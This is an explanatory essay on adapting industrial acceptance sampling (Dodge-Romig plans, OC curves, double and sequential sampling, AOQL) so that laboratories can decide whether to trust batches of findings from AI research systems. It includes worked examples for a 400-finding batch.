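# Acceptance sampling for batches of AI-generated research findings

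## What it means to accept or reject a batch of findings

Acceptance sampling is a quality control method in which an inspector checks a small random sample from a batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Engineers in the American telephone industry developed its theory in the 1920s. Armies and manufacturers later adopted it, and international standards still contain tables for it.

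AI research systems have created a similar problem. Such a system proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the code to test them, and reports the results with little human help. Suppose one delivers 400 findings to a laboratory that has money to replicate 40. A finding is one checkable claim, such as that a certain gene is more active in one tissue than in another. Replicating it means testing it with new data or an independent analysis, which can cost far more than producing it did. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) starts from a larger case, a system that tests two thousand hypotheses in one night. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI lowers the cost of producing papers faster than the cost of checking them, there may be more claims than researchers can credibly evaluate.

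So the laboratory has to decide what it can justifiably conclude about the other 360 findings from the 40 it checked. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied acceptance sampling to this decision, so the argument has to rely on the older theory and a few proposals for related kinds of output.

### Origins in telephone manufacturing

Western Electric made AT&T's telephone equipment in such large quantities that testing every part was expensive. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on the problem at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer of a batch at the lowest inspection cost. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates the main ideas to 1924, for a guarantee about each batch, and 1927, for a guarantee about the average quality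 of everything that leaves inspection.

In Dodge and Romig's simplest procedure, the inspector tests a fixed number of pieces. If the number of faulty ones is within an allowed limit, the batch passes. Otherwise, the inspector tests every remaining piece and corrects or replaces the bad ones, a step now called rectifying inspection. This made bad batches expensive, which they report led plants to control quality during production instead.

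Rectifying inspection only works if the test leaves the piece intact. The military first used acceptance sampling on bullets, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testing a bullet means firing it, so an army can't test them all, but if it tests none it may discover the duds in battle. Bell Laboratories staff helped to design the sampling plans for war material, which grew into the military standard MIL-STD-105, as *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts. The last version was the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department has since retired it, but the international series ISO 2859 continues the approach. The 1989 text lists "data or records" among the things an inspector may sample, so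 applying it to a table of research results would not have been a complete departure.

One difficulty with destructive tests also applies to replication, even though replication does not use up a finding. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) shows that the plans in ISO 2859-2 give a guarantee about the whole batch, including the sample, while a buyer whose sample was destroyed in testing owns only the remainder. The laboratory is in a similar position because it already has verdicts on the 40 findings it sampled and wants to know about the other 360. If 20 of the 400 are wrong and the sample happens to contain none of them, the error rate is 5% in the batch but 5.6% among the unchecked findings. The gap is small here but grows as the sample becomes a larger share of the batch.

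Rejection is harder to carry over from manufacturing to research. A laboratory that has the resources for only 40 replications cannot respond to a bad sample by running 360 more. It can discard the batch, send it back to whoever runs the system, or keep the findings as unverified leads. Dodge and Romig thought it didn't matter who inspects a rejected batch, since the consumer would probably end up paying for the inspection.

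### Batches, plans and risks

Dodge and Romig define a batch, which they call a lot, as pieces from a common source that the producer offers for inspection together. They add that the pieces should come from essentially the same conditions, and that inspectors should avoid mixing goods likely to differ in quality. For findings, that would mean one version of the system, working with the same tools on comparable data and questions. A folder that mixes findings in genetics and labour economics would not meet this definition, even if they all arrived on the same day.

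The producer is the AI system and the people who run it. The consumer is whoever relies on the findings, and may be part of the same organization. Dodge and Romig, for example, count one department of a factory as the consumer of another's parts. A research group that bases its next experiments on its own AI system's findings is both producer and consumer, so it bears the consequences of both kinds of mistake described below.

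A sampling plan sets how many items to check and how many failures to allow. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, an inspector checks 170 pieces from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than two are faulty. A batch with 3% faulty pieces still has a 10% chance of passing. The 10% is the consumer's risk, and the 3% is the rejectable error rate, the level at which a batch should rarely pass (industry calls it the lot tolerance percent defective). Batches from a process that normally turns out 0.45% faulty pieces fail about 4% of the time. This is the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting good work, which Dodge and Romig calculated at the factory's usual quality. Later standards start instead from an acceptable error rate, the acceptance quality limit or AQL, at which a batch should nearly always pass. A plan's operating characteristic curve shows its full behaviour by plotting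 the probability of acceptance against the true error rate.

When a batch's error rate falls between the acceptable and rejectable rates, the plan guarantees little about whether the batch will be accepted. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) call this range the indifference zone in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They simulated inspections of IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled for positive or negative sentiment, in which about 2% of the labels are wrong. With an acceptable rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 3%, the inspections sometimes accepted the data and sometimes rejected it. These mixed results were not a fault in the plan, because the data's error rate lay between the two limits the researchers had set.

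For an AI research system, the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch of several hundred mostly sound results because of an unlucky sample. The consumer's risk is the chance of building on a batch that should have been rejected. Both calculations assume that inspection never overlooks a defect, as Dodge and Romig state explicitly. That assumption is much more reasonable for measuring a metal part with a gauge than for replicating a finding, because a replication can make an inspection error by failing a true finding or passing a false one.

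### What counts as a defect

The military standard defines a defect as any departure of a unit from its specified requirements, so somebody has to write the requirements first. The requirement for a lamp can be a minimum brightness, but there are several possible requirements for a finding, and the same finding can meet one and fail another.

The easiest check is a rerun, which executes the original code on the original data. A true finding can fail this check, and Kubota and colleagues mention missing code, changed software versions and undocumented settings among the usual causes. Data leakage, where the material used to train a model also contains the material used to test it, can let a false finding pass because the rerun returns the same inflated score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) studies how well auditors detect leakage and three other faults in the work of AI research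 systems. The researchers planted the leaks by hand because leakage was rare or absent in the projects that the two systems under study had produced on their own.

Kubota and colleagues borrow a finer division of checks from earlier work in sociology. A checker can repeat the analysis on the same data and code, vary the analytic choices, collect new data by the original procedure, or look for the result with other methods and in other settings. The share of defects in a batch depends heavily on which check is used, so an error rate means little unless the report states which one it was.

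A result can also pass every statistical check and still be overstated in the write-up. For example, "associated with" becomes "causes", or a result in mice becomes advice for patients. Dodge and Romig allowed for requirements looser than a numerical limit, such as "accepted standards of good workmanship". Two checkers would need a written rule of that sort, with examples, to agree on whether an interpretation is overstated.

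One finding may have several faults. Kubota and colleagues cite a well-known economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff that linked public debt above 90% of national income to sharply lower growth. A graduate student replicating the paper found a spreadsheet error, selectively excluded data and an unconventional weighting of countries. Under the military standard, this finding would have several defects but count as one defective unit, and a plan that counts wrong findings has to count it once.

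Industry also sorts defects by how much harm they do. A single limit loose enough to tolerate scratches would let dangerous faults through, and one strict enough for dangerous faults would reject almost every batch over scratches. The right-hand column below is only a suggestion for how the classes might apply to findings.

| Class | Department of Defense definition, in brief | Possible counterpart among findings |
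|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job | A false claim that a drug dose is safe; invented data behind a result that others will act on |
| Major | Likely to cause failure or materially reduce usefulness | An effect that does not hold up under independent analysis; a test score inflated by leakage |
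| Minor | Unlikely to reduce usefulness materially | A rounding slip, or slightly strong wording that leaves the conclusion standing |

The standard lets the buyer set a separate acceptable rate for each class. Dodge and Romig doubt whether vital characteristics should be checked by sampling when the inspector could feasibly test every piece. By the same reasoning, a finding that will decide how doctors treat patients needs its own replication, even if the rest of its batch did well.

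### The batch, the system and the single finding

A laboratory with 40 results may want to know whether the batch is good enough, whether the system that produced it is good enough, or whether a particular finding is true. These questions are easy to confuse, but the 40 results provide very different evidence for each.

Acceptance sampling was designed to decide whether to accept or reject a batch, not to measure its quality. Dodge and Romig say that the count of defects in the sample determines what the inspector does and does not "estimate" the lot, and NIST makes the same point. A laboratory that wants to publish an error rate needs a different calculation, and usually a larger sample.

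Whether the system is good enough depends on its long-run error rate, including in batches it has not yet produced. NIST reports a distinction that Dodge drew in 1969 between acceptance sampling, which determines whether to accept or reject the immediate lot, and acceptance quality control, which concerns the long run. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) also treats a process and a lot as separate objects of assessment. The military standard connects the two, since its AQL is a limit on the average quality of a continuing series of batches. But it presupposes a stable process, and an AI system may not be the same process after its developer replaces the underlying model. For an isolated batch, the standard refers users to the operating characteristic curve to find a plan that gives the protection they need.

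Dodge and Romig say that sampling does not aim to make sure each piece conforms. If a batch of 400 findings passes with an error rate of 5%, 20 of them are wrong, and passing does not identify which ones. Someone about to spend a year working on a particular finding from the batch should have it replicated first.

### Proposals to apply the method to AI output

The idea of sampling information in this way is older than generative AI. *Generating a sampling plan for testing generated content* (Chandra, Jose and Rao, 2004) is a patent application for software that chooses a sampling plan for catalogue entries and technical data. "Generated" here mostly means typed in by people. The software takes the size of the batch, the worst quality the customer will tolerate, and past influences on quality, such as the competence of the staff, the complexity of the material and the quality of its sources.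 For AI-generated findings, natural replacements for these influences would be the model version, the difficulty of the topic and the quality of the dataset. The application also shows how easy it is to confuse the terms. It describes the consumer's risk as the probability that an accepted batch is bad, but its formulas use the probability that a bad batch is accepted.

It also counts every field of every record as a separate unit, so fifty records of ten fields make a batch of 500. Klie and colleagues are more careful with their annotated texts. They advise sampling whole sentences, not single labels, because errors within a sentence tend to depend on each other. Errors also tend to depend on each other when an AI system draws ten claims from one corrupted dataset.

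Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to bring acceptance sampling to data annotation, and they calculate that it can cut the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating the error rate. Even so, with an acceptable error rate of 2% and a rejectable rate of 5%, their single-sample plans for two real datasets required 278 and 305 checks. An expert can look over that many labels, but few laboratories could replicate 300 findings.

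The most direct proposal for AI agents is *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a July 2026 essay on the personal blog tianpan.co. It suggests grouping an agent's code changes or summaries by workflow, setting an acceptable rate for each kind of fault (4% for cosmetic faults in documentation, 0.1% for wrong refund decisions), and having a person review the whole group when the sample fails. The author complains that "almost nobody in AI engineering has picked it up". The essay is not evidence that the method works. It also switches between two of the questions above, since it uses the sample to accept or reject a batch but then says the sample's purpose is to judge the process.

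Researchers who study AI science systems have mostly tried other remedies. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* builds control of the false discovery rate, the fraction of reported findings that are false, into the software that runs the tests. This limits chance errors, provided each test is valid. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) helps people explore the papers of an AI system called FARS and pick out those that deserve closer human review. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but papers chosen this way can't represent the rest as a random sample can.

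The closest research is *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), which cites Dodge and Romig and examines how far a reader should trust an AI-written document after checking a few of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak assume that half of all documents are flawless and that the rest each contain a fixed number of false claims. A document passes only if every checked claim is true. If a flawed document contains two false claims and the reader checks five claims, it passes 22% of the time when it has 10 claims and 88% of the time when it has 80. A pass therefore raises the reader's confidence that a document is flawless from 50% to 82% for a 10-claim document, but only to 53% for an 80-claim one.

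Much of the discouraging result for large batches comes from the experiment's standard, which counts a document as reliable only if it contains no false claims. That is stricter than any standard Dodge and Romig set for batches of telephone parts. By error rate, the long document is much better than the short one, since two false claims make up 2.5% of the long document and 20% of the short one. When the number of false claims grew with the document, staying at about a fifth of the total, confidence after a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. The experiment also used documents assembled from benchmark claims whose truth was already known, and a checker with perfect judgement. It therefore isolates the effect of checking too few claims and leaves open how real AI output and fallible checkers would change the result.

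## Designing a sampling plan for one batch

The laboratory with 400 findings has to choose four numbers before it replicates anything. Suppose it wants to accept a batch in which 5% of the findings are wrong (its acceptable error rate) and reject one in which 20% are wrong (its rejectable error rate). It also allows a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%, which *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives as the usual values in industry. The smallest plan that meets all four requirements checks 38 findings and accepts the batch if at most 4 fail. This is just within the laboratory's budget of 40 replications.

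The two error rates are illustrative, and a laboratory whose findings guide medical treatment would want lower ones. The calculations assume that every replication gives the right result, which is optimistic, and that the sample is random. Dodge and Romig describe choosing the sample by drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl. A random number generator works too, as long as the people who run the AI system can't control which findings it picks.

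### The probability of acceptance

Call the number of findings in the batch N and the number of wrong ones D. The plan checks n findings and allows c failures. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample with exactly i wrong findings combines i of the D wrong ones with n − i of the N − D true ones, so there are C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) samples of that sort. The batch passes if i is anything from 0 to c, which gives

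P(accept) = Σ (i = 0 to c) C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula, and it is exact for a batch of any size. It allows for the fact that each check removes one finding from the pool, which changes the odds for the next check. When the batch is much larger than the sample, that change is negligible and every check has about the same probability p of failing. The simpler binomial formula, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses, then comes close enough:

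P(accept) = Σ (i = 0 to c) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

For 38 checks and an error rate of 5%, the probability of no failures is 0.95³⁸, or 14.2%. The probability of one failure is 28.5%, of two 27.7%, of three 17.5% and of four 8.1%. These add up to 96.0%, so the plan, which accepts up to four failures, rejects a batch at the acceptable error rate about 4% of the time. Repeating the calculation at other error rates gives the operating characteristic curve.

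| True error rate | Wrong findings among the 400 | Chance of acceptance, binomial | Chance of acceptance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 40 | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 15% | 60 | 30.7% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| 25% | 100 | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The two formulas never differ here by much more than one percentage point. A batch with 40 wrong findings, twice the acceptable rate, passes two times out of three. If that is too often, the rejectable rate has been set too high, and lowering it will require more checks.

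If an AI system makes errors at a steady rate p, the number of wrong findings will still vary by chance from batch to batch, and the binomial formula gives the exact probability that the next batch will pass. For the same reason, Dodge and Romig treated the sample as coming from the factory's general output when they calculated the producer's risk. They used the finite-batch formula for the consumer's risk, which concerns one particular batch.

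### Finding the smallest plan

Setting the two risks equal to their limits produces two equations for n and c. NIST notes that these have no simple, direct solution, so software searches for one by trial and error. In this example, the search is short enough to do by hand. We start with no failures allowed and raise the number of checks until a batch with 20% wrong findings passes no more than 10% of the time. We then calculate how often that plan would reject a batch with only 5% wrong. If it would do so too often, we allow one more failure and repeat both steps.

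| Failures allowed | Fewest checks that keep the consumer's risk within 10% | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 43% |
| 1 | 18 | 23% |
| 2 | 25 | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 38 | 4.0% |

All five plans protect the consumer about equally well. The bottom plan uses 27 more checks than the top one, and their only benefit is that good batches are less likely to be rejected by chance. With 37 checks and 4 failures allowed, a batch with 20% wrong findings would pass 11.2% of the time by the binomial formula and 10.06% by the exact one. Both are over the limit, so a plan that allows 4 failures needs at least 38 checks.

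### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The same 38 checks would be enough if the laboratory had 40,000 findings instead of 400. The chance of accepting a batch with 20% wrong findings would rise only from 8.8% to 9.9%. The plan distinguishes bad batches from good ones by the number of failures in the sample, and the expected number is about 7.6 at an error rate of 20% and 1.9 at 5%, regardless of batch size. Batch size matters much only when the sample is a large part of the batch. In a batch of 100, the consumer's risk would fall to about 5% because the sample would cover more than a third of the findings.

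When no failures are allowed, inspecting a fixed share of each batch makes large batches more likely to fail than small ones of the same quality, although many people expect a fixed share to be fair. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* reports that factories commonly inspected 5%, 10% or 20% of each batch before modern sampling plans spread, often with no failures allowed. It calculates that if 4% of the pieces are defective and 10% are inspected under that rule, a batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, a batch of 100 passes 65% of the time, a batch of 200 passes 42% of the time and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time.

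According to the textbook, a producer under such a rule would want its goods inspected in lots of 50. A company that sells a research system's findings could easily arrange this by delivering them in many small folders. A 10% rule happens to give 40 checks for the laboratory's 400 findings, which is close to the right number, but it would give only five for a folder of 50.

### Samples with no failures

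A sample with no defects can come from a batch that has some. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes the habit of demanding a perfect sample to the "illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". Surgeons reporting on new operations have been prone to a similar mistake. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) points out that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The approximation is good when n is over 30.

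The 3 comes from the binomial formula. With an error rate of p, the probability that n checks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

If all 38 replications succeed, the upper limit is still 7.9% by the rule of thumb and 7.6% by the full calculation. If a batch of 400 had 28 wrong findings, a sample of 38 would include none of them about one time in 18. In a large batch, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 replications with no failures.

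A rule that allows no failures can still be a sensible way to screen out bad batches with few checks. The 11-check plan in the table above needs less than a third as many checks as the 38-check plan and keeps the same consumer's risk. But it rejects 43% of batches at the acceptable error rate, and even a system that is wrong 1% of the time would have about one batch in ten rejected. It suits a laboratory that expects almost no errors, or one that loses little by rejecting good work.

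### Error rates that are close together or near zero

The example needs few checks because 5% and 20% are far apart. *Attribute Sampling Plans* shows how fast the number of checks rises as the two rates get closer. For a batch of 500 items, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%, telling a 5% error rate from a 15% one takes 51 checks. Telling 5% from 8% takes 226, nearly half the batch. In an example from *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), by the US military testing group STAT T&E COE, telling 10% from 20% takes 86 checks with both risks at 10%.

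The share of failures in a sample varies by chance, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks. Halving the gap between the acceptable and rejectable failure rates therefore requires about four times as many checks, other things being equal. If the laboratory lowered its rejectable rate from 20% to 10% and kept everything else the same, it would need roughly 150 replications for its batch of 400, and about 230 for a very large batch.

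Distinguishing between two very low error rates takes many checks, even when one rate is several times the other. Suppose the laboratory wanted to accept batches with 0.5% wrong findings and reject those with 2%. The ratio is still four to one, but 38 checks would find an average of only 0.2 failures in the good batch and 0.8 in the bad one, and would find none in the bad batch nearly half the time. A large batch would need about 460 checks. In a batch of 400, the two rates mean 2 and 8 wrong findings, and the exact formula gives 215 checks with 2 failures allowed.

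Forty replications can detect a system that gets a fifth of its findings wrong, but they are too few to confirm that a system's error rate is below one in fifty.

### Taking the sample in two parts

When each replication is expensive, the laboratory can save money by looking at its early results before paying for the rest. The simplest way is to keep the same plan but stop at the fifth failure, which is already enough to reject the batch. This doesn't change either risk. If 20% of the findings are wrong, the laboratory runs about 24 checks on average. If 5% are wrong, it saves almost nothing because it rarely sees a fifth failure.

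Double sampling saves checks on good batches too. The inspector accepts the batch if a first sample contains very few failures and rejects it if the sample contains many. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample and decides on the combined total. For a batch of 1,000 and error rates of 1% and 5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134, allowing 3 failures, with a double plan that uses up to two samples of 88. Under the double plan, the inspector accepts the batch if the first sample contains 0 or 1 failures and rejects it if there are 4 or more. If there are 2 or 3, the inspector takes the second sample and accepts the batch if the full 176 contain no more than 4 failures. The two plans have almost the same consumer's risk, but the double plan needs fewer checks on average at every error rate.

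A similar plan for the running example starts with 23 replications. The laboratory accepts the batch if at most 1 fails and rejects it if 4 or more fail. If 2 or 3 fail, it replicates another 23 findings and accepts the batch if no more than 5 of the 46 fail. The chances of acceptance are 96%, 67% and 9% at error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, almost the same as under the single plan. The average number of replications is 30 at an error rate of 5%, 34 at 10% and 29 at 20%, compared with 38 under the single plan.

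A double plan can save money, but its cost is harder to predict. At an error rate of 10%, the laboratory needs the second sample about half the time, and it cannot pay for 46 replications. A double plan suits a budget that covers many batches, where cheap decisions offset expensive ones, much better than it suits a single grant with a fixed ceiling.

Dodge and Romig found that double sampling usually reduced inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 50%, with the largest savings for large batches of good quality. They also found that interruptions and extra handling often made single sampling the better choice. They thought many people still preferred double sampling because it seemed to give a batch a second chance.

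### Deciding after every replication

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes Abraham Wald's method, which allows a decision after every check. The investigator chooses the two risks in advance and keeps collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough for one action or the other.

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the results so far if 20% of findings were wrong, divided by their probability if 5% were wrong. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, which is 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* gives Wald's two stopping limits, which depend only on the risks. The laboratory rejects the batch when the ratio reaches (1 − consumer's risk)/producer's risk, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. It accepts the batch when the ratio falls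 to consumer's risk/(1 − producer's risk), here 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

The laboratory would accept the batch after 14 successes in a row, and each failure would add about eight to the number of successes needed. It would reject the batch on the third failure if that came within the first ten replications. The standard approximation gives an average of about 21 replications for a batch with 5% wrong findings and 17 for one with 20%. The true averages are a little higher because the ratio usually overshoots the limit.

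Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with risks as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen error rates. Their proof does not cover the rates in between. When the error rate is near 11%, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the average number of observations increases to about 27. A single run can last much longer because the rule sets no maximum. A laboratory that can afford only 40 replications would have to decide beforehand when to stop and how to judge the batch at that point, then recalculate both risks.

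BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that faults occur independently and is meant mainly for batches from a continuing process. It allows sequential plans for an isolated batch only if the batch is large and its expected error rate is well below 10%. An isolated batch of 400 findings that might be 20% wrong falls outside that advice, so the laboratory would need to compute its own plan from the exact formula instead of using the published tables.

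The larger obstacle is probably time. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, even double sampling is very difficult or impossible when testing takes a long time, as with food safety tests that take two or three days. A replication in biology can take months. If each took three months and the laboratory ran them one at a time, 21 replications would take more than five years. Running them in groups of eight or ten, with a decision after each group, would keep part of the saving and finish much sooner. Sequential checking works best for findings that a second analyst can test within a day or so, such as those that depend on public data.

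### Replicating everything after a rejection

So far the plan only decides whether a batch passes. Under rectifying inspection, the laboratory would also replicate every finding in a rejected batch and correct or remove the wrong ones. Dodge and Romig used this step to guarantee a minimum average quality after inspection, however bad the incoming batches are.

The average is easy to derive. Suppose a system produces wrong findings at a steady rate p. If a batch passes, the laboratory has corrected any wrong findings in the sample, and the N − n unchecked findings still contain p × (N − n) wrong ones on average. If the batch fails, the laboratory checks everything and no wrong findings remain. Multiplying the first number by the probability of acceptance and dividing by the batch size gives

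average outgoing error rate = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

The average number of checks follows in the same way. The laboratory always pays for n, and it pays for the other N − n whenever it rejects the batch:

average number of checks = n + (1 − P(accept)) × (N − n)

| Error rate before inspection | Average error rate after inspection | Average replications per batch of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 52 |
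| 10% | 6.1% | 157 |
| 15% | 4.2% | 289 |
| 20% | 1.8% | 364 |

As the incoming work gets worse, the average outgoing rate rises at first and then falls, because the laboratory replicates more batches in full. Batches that arrive with 20% wrong findings leave with a lower error rate, on average, than those that arrive with 5%. The peak, which industry calls the average outgoing quality limit or AOQL, is about 6.1% and occurs when about 9.5% of incoming findings are wrong. If the system does not drift, the laboratory could promise, without knowing how good the system is, that in the long run no more than about 6% of the findings it releases are wrong.

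The formula assumes that a correct item replaces each defective one. This works for parts such as relays, but a laboratory would usually just delete a false finding because it has no correct one to put in its place. Deletion leaves fewer findings in total and raises the peak slightly, to about 6.3%. Dodge and Romig considered the same problem and thought the difference too small to matter at the low defect rates in their tables.

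The limit describes an average over many batches, and a particular accepted batch can be much worse. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023), which reproduces many of Dodge and Romig's tables, recommends plans based on the outgoing average when batches are mixed in a common storeroom and can no longer be told apart. A shared database of findings from many runs of a system would be similar. A plan based on the rejectable error rate gives more useful protection to someone who buys a single batch and keeps it separate.

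The laboratory can hardly afford to replicate every failed batch in full, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Replicating a whole batch would take ten times its budget. Even if the system performs exactly at the acceptable error rate, the average is 52 replications per batch, because 4% of batches fail by chance and each of those requires all 400 replications. At an error rate of 10%, the average is almost four times the budget.

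The amount of work a rejection causes also affects which plan takes the least work overall. At an error rate of 5%, the plan with 11 checks and no failures allowed rejects so many batches that rectifying inspection would take 179 replications on average, compared with 52 for the plan with 38 checks. Dodge and Romig found the same pattern in a factory example, where a sample of 75 with no failures allowed led to an average of 340 inspections per batch, compared with 205 for a sample of 170 with two failures allowed.

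Full replication is realistic when each check takes little effort. After a rejection, the laboratory could probably rerun the original code for all 400 findings and correct any that failed. The promise about outgoing quality would then cover only faults that a rerun can detect, which do not include data leakage.

Dodge and Romig expected the long-run average to exceed half the AOQL only rarely, because the expense pushed factories to fix the causes of bad batches. For an AI system, this pressure works only if the people who pay for the replications can also change the system. A laboratory that rents access to a commercial model may be unable to fix it, and the vendor may not pay for any of the replications.

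### Discarding the batch

A laboratory that can't replicate every finding may discard rejected batches instead. This leaves the operating characteristic curve unchanged, so a batch with 20% wrong findings still has only about a 9% chance of being accepted. But it removes the limit on average outgoing quality, because that limit depended on mixing accepted batches with fully corrected ones.

*Statistical Quality Control* illustrates the loss with a process that steadily produces 4% defective pieces. The inspector checks 5 pieces from each batch of 50 and rejects the batch if any are defective. This rejects 18.5% of the batches, and those that pass are still 3.6% defective. This small improvement comes entirely from the five pieces the inspector found to be good. The other 45 are 4% defective on average, as they would be without inspection. Once the inspector removes the defective pieces found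 in the samples, the rejected batches are not appreciably worse than the accepted ones.

The same would happen with an AI system that is wrong 10% of the time in every batch. The 38-check plan would discard a third of its output, and 10% of the unchecked findings in the accepted batches would still be wrong. If the error rate were 20% in every batch, the plan would discard nine batches out of ten, and the unchecked findings in the accepted batches would be no better than those in the discarded ones.

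Discarding rejected batches improves the average only if some batches are really worse than others. Suppose half of a system's batches have 5% wrong findings and the other half have 20%, so that the overall rate is 12.5%. The plan accepts 96% of the better batches and 10% of the worse ones. About 6.4% of the unchecked findings in accepted batches are then wrong, down from 12.5%, because the plan rejects most of the worse batches.

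The laboratory could also send a rejected batch back to whoever runs the system, but the operator might return it unchanged. If the laboratory then draws a new sample from the same 400 findings, the overall probability of accepting a batch with 80 wrong findings rises from 9% to 17%. The laboratory should therefore record rejected batches and require an account of what has changed before it samples one again.

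## What a passed sample says about the system and about a single finding

Suppose 2 of the laboratory's 38 replications fail. Its plan allows up to 4 failures, so the batch passes. How the system makes mistakes determines what the laboratory can conclude about the other 362 findings, any one of them, and the system's next batch.

### The batch and the process that made it

The SAS documentation page *Types of Sampling Plans* distinguishes Type A sampling, where the sample represents one finite batch, from Type B sampling, where it represents a series of batches or the process that produces them. Type A uses the hypergeometric formula and Type B uses the binomial, which give nearly the same results for the laboratory's plan. But a Type A probability assumes only that the sample is random and the replications are correct, while a Type B probability also assumes that the system keeps making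 errors independently and at the same rate.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that confusing these two problems led to badly designed studies. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) calls a study enumerative if it is meant to decide what to do with the material at hand, such as how much to pay for a shipload of ore. He calls it analytic if it is meant to decide what to do about the process, because then the results that matter are in the future. He suggests imagining a sample of 100%, which here would mean replicating all 400 findings. That would show the laboratory how many are wrong, apart from any mistakes in the replications, but not whether the system will do as well on next year's questions.

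The 362 unchecked findings belong to the enumerative problem because they already exist. *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (Deming, 1942) had already separated predictions about existing product from predictions about product that may not have been made yet. For existing product, a larger random sample can reduce the sampling error as much as the laboratory wants. For future product, Deming argues that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision, because nobody has data on future conditions. He quotes an airline's assurance that its new aircraft would be tested for 1,250 hours "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover all future conditions.

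The Type B curve can still be useful. Deming accepts calculations that are conditional on the circumstances of the test, provided somebody who knows the subject can argue that those circumstances will continue. He describes a railway that tested loads of iron ore pellets for two years and found little correlation between the length of a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers could use this result the following year because they were confident that the correlation would stay about the same. Statistical theory couldn't have given them that confidence. After the airline's letter, Deming made experts specify in advance the range of conditions a test would cover. For an AI research system, that would mean listing the model version, tools, datasets and kinds of question, and treating the error rate as unknown outside them.

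### Why a steady error rate defeats sorting

Even when the system doesn't change, the number of defects in a sample can be uncorrelated with the number in the rest of the batch. In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood showed that this happens when every item is defective independently and with the same fixed probability. Barnett (1991) works through the proof in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*.

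We can picture the system tossing a weighted coin for each finding, with a 10% chance that the finding is wrong. The laboratory checks 38 findings at random. The tosses are independent, so the results in the sample don't affect the other 362. On average 36.2 of the unchecked findings are wrong, whether the sample contains no failures or ten. In general, the number of wrong findings in the remainder follows a binomial distribution with N − n trials and error rate p, which does not depend on r, the number of failures in the sample.

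This is why discarding rejected batches did not make the unchecked findings more accurate when the system's error rate was steady. Deming's *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis* (1986), compares sampling under these conditions to tossing a coin. Wheeler's *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1* (2014) mentions a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and accepted or rejected all of them based on a sample of six, and calls this rolling dice.

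It is possible to take Mood's result too far. Barnett was replying to an article in the magazine *Quality Australia* that had concluded from it that a sample contains no information about its batch. He points out that the sample is part of the batch, so the expected number of wrong findings in the whole batch is

(N − n) × p + r

With an error rate of 10%, the expected number of defects in the whole batch is 36.2 after a clean sample and 44.2 after a sample with 8 failures. The correlation between the number of defects in the sample and the number in the whole batch is the square root of n/N, or about 0.31 here. A buyer who receives the entire batch, including any failed items, therefore learns something from the sample about how many defects the batch contains. But if the inspector replaces the failed items with good ones, the only defects left are in the remainder, and the sample gives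 no information about how many there are. The same is true if a laboratory deletes the findings that failed.

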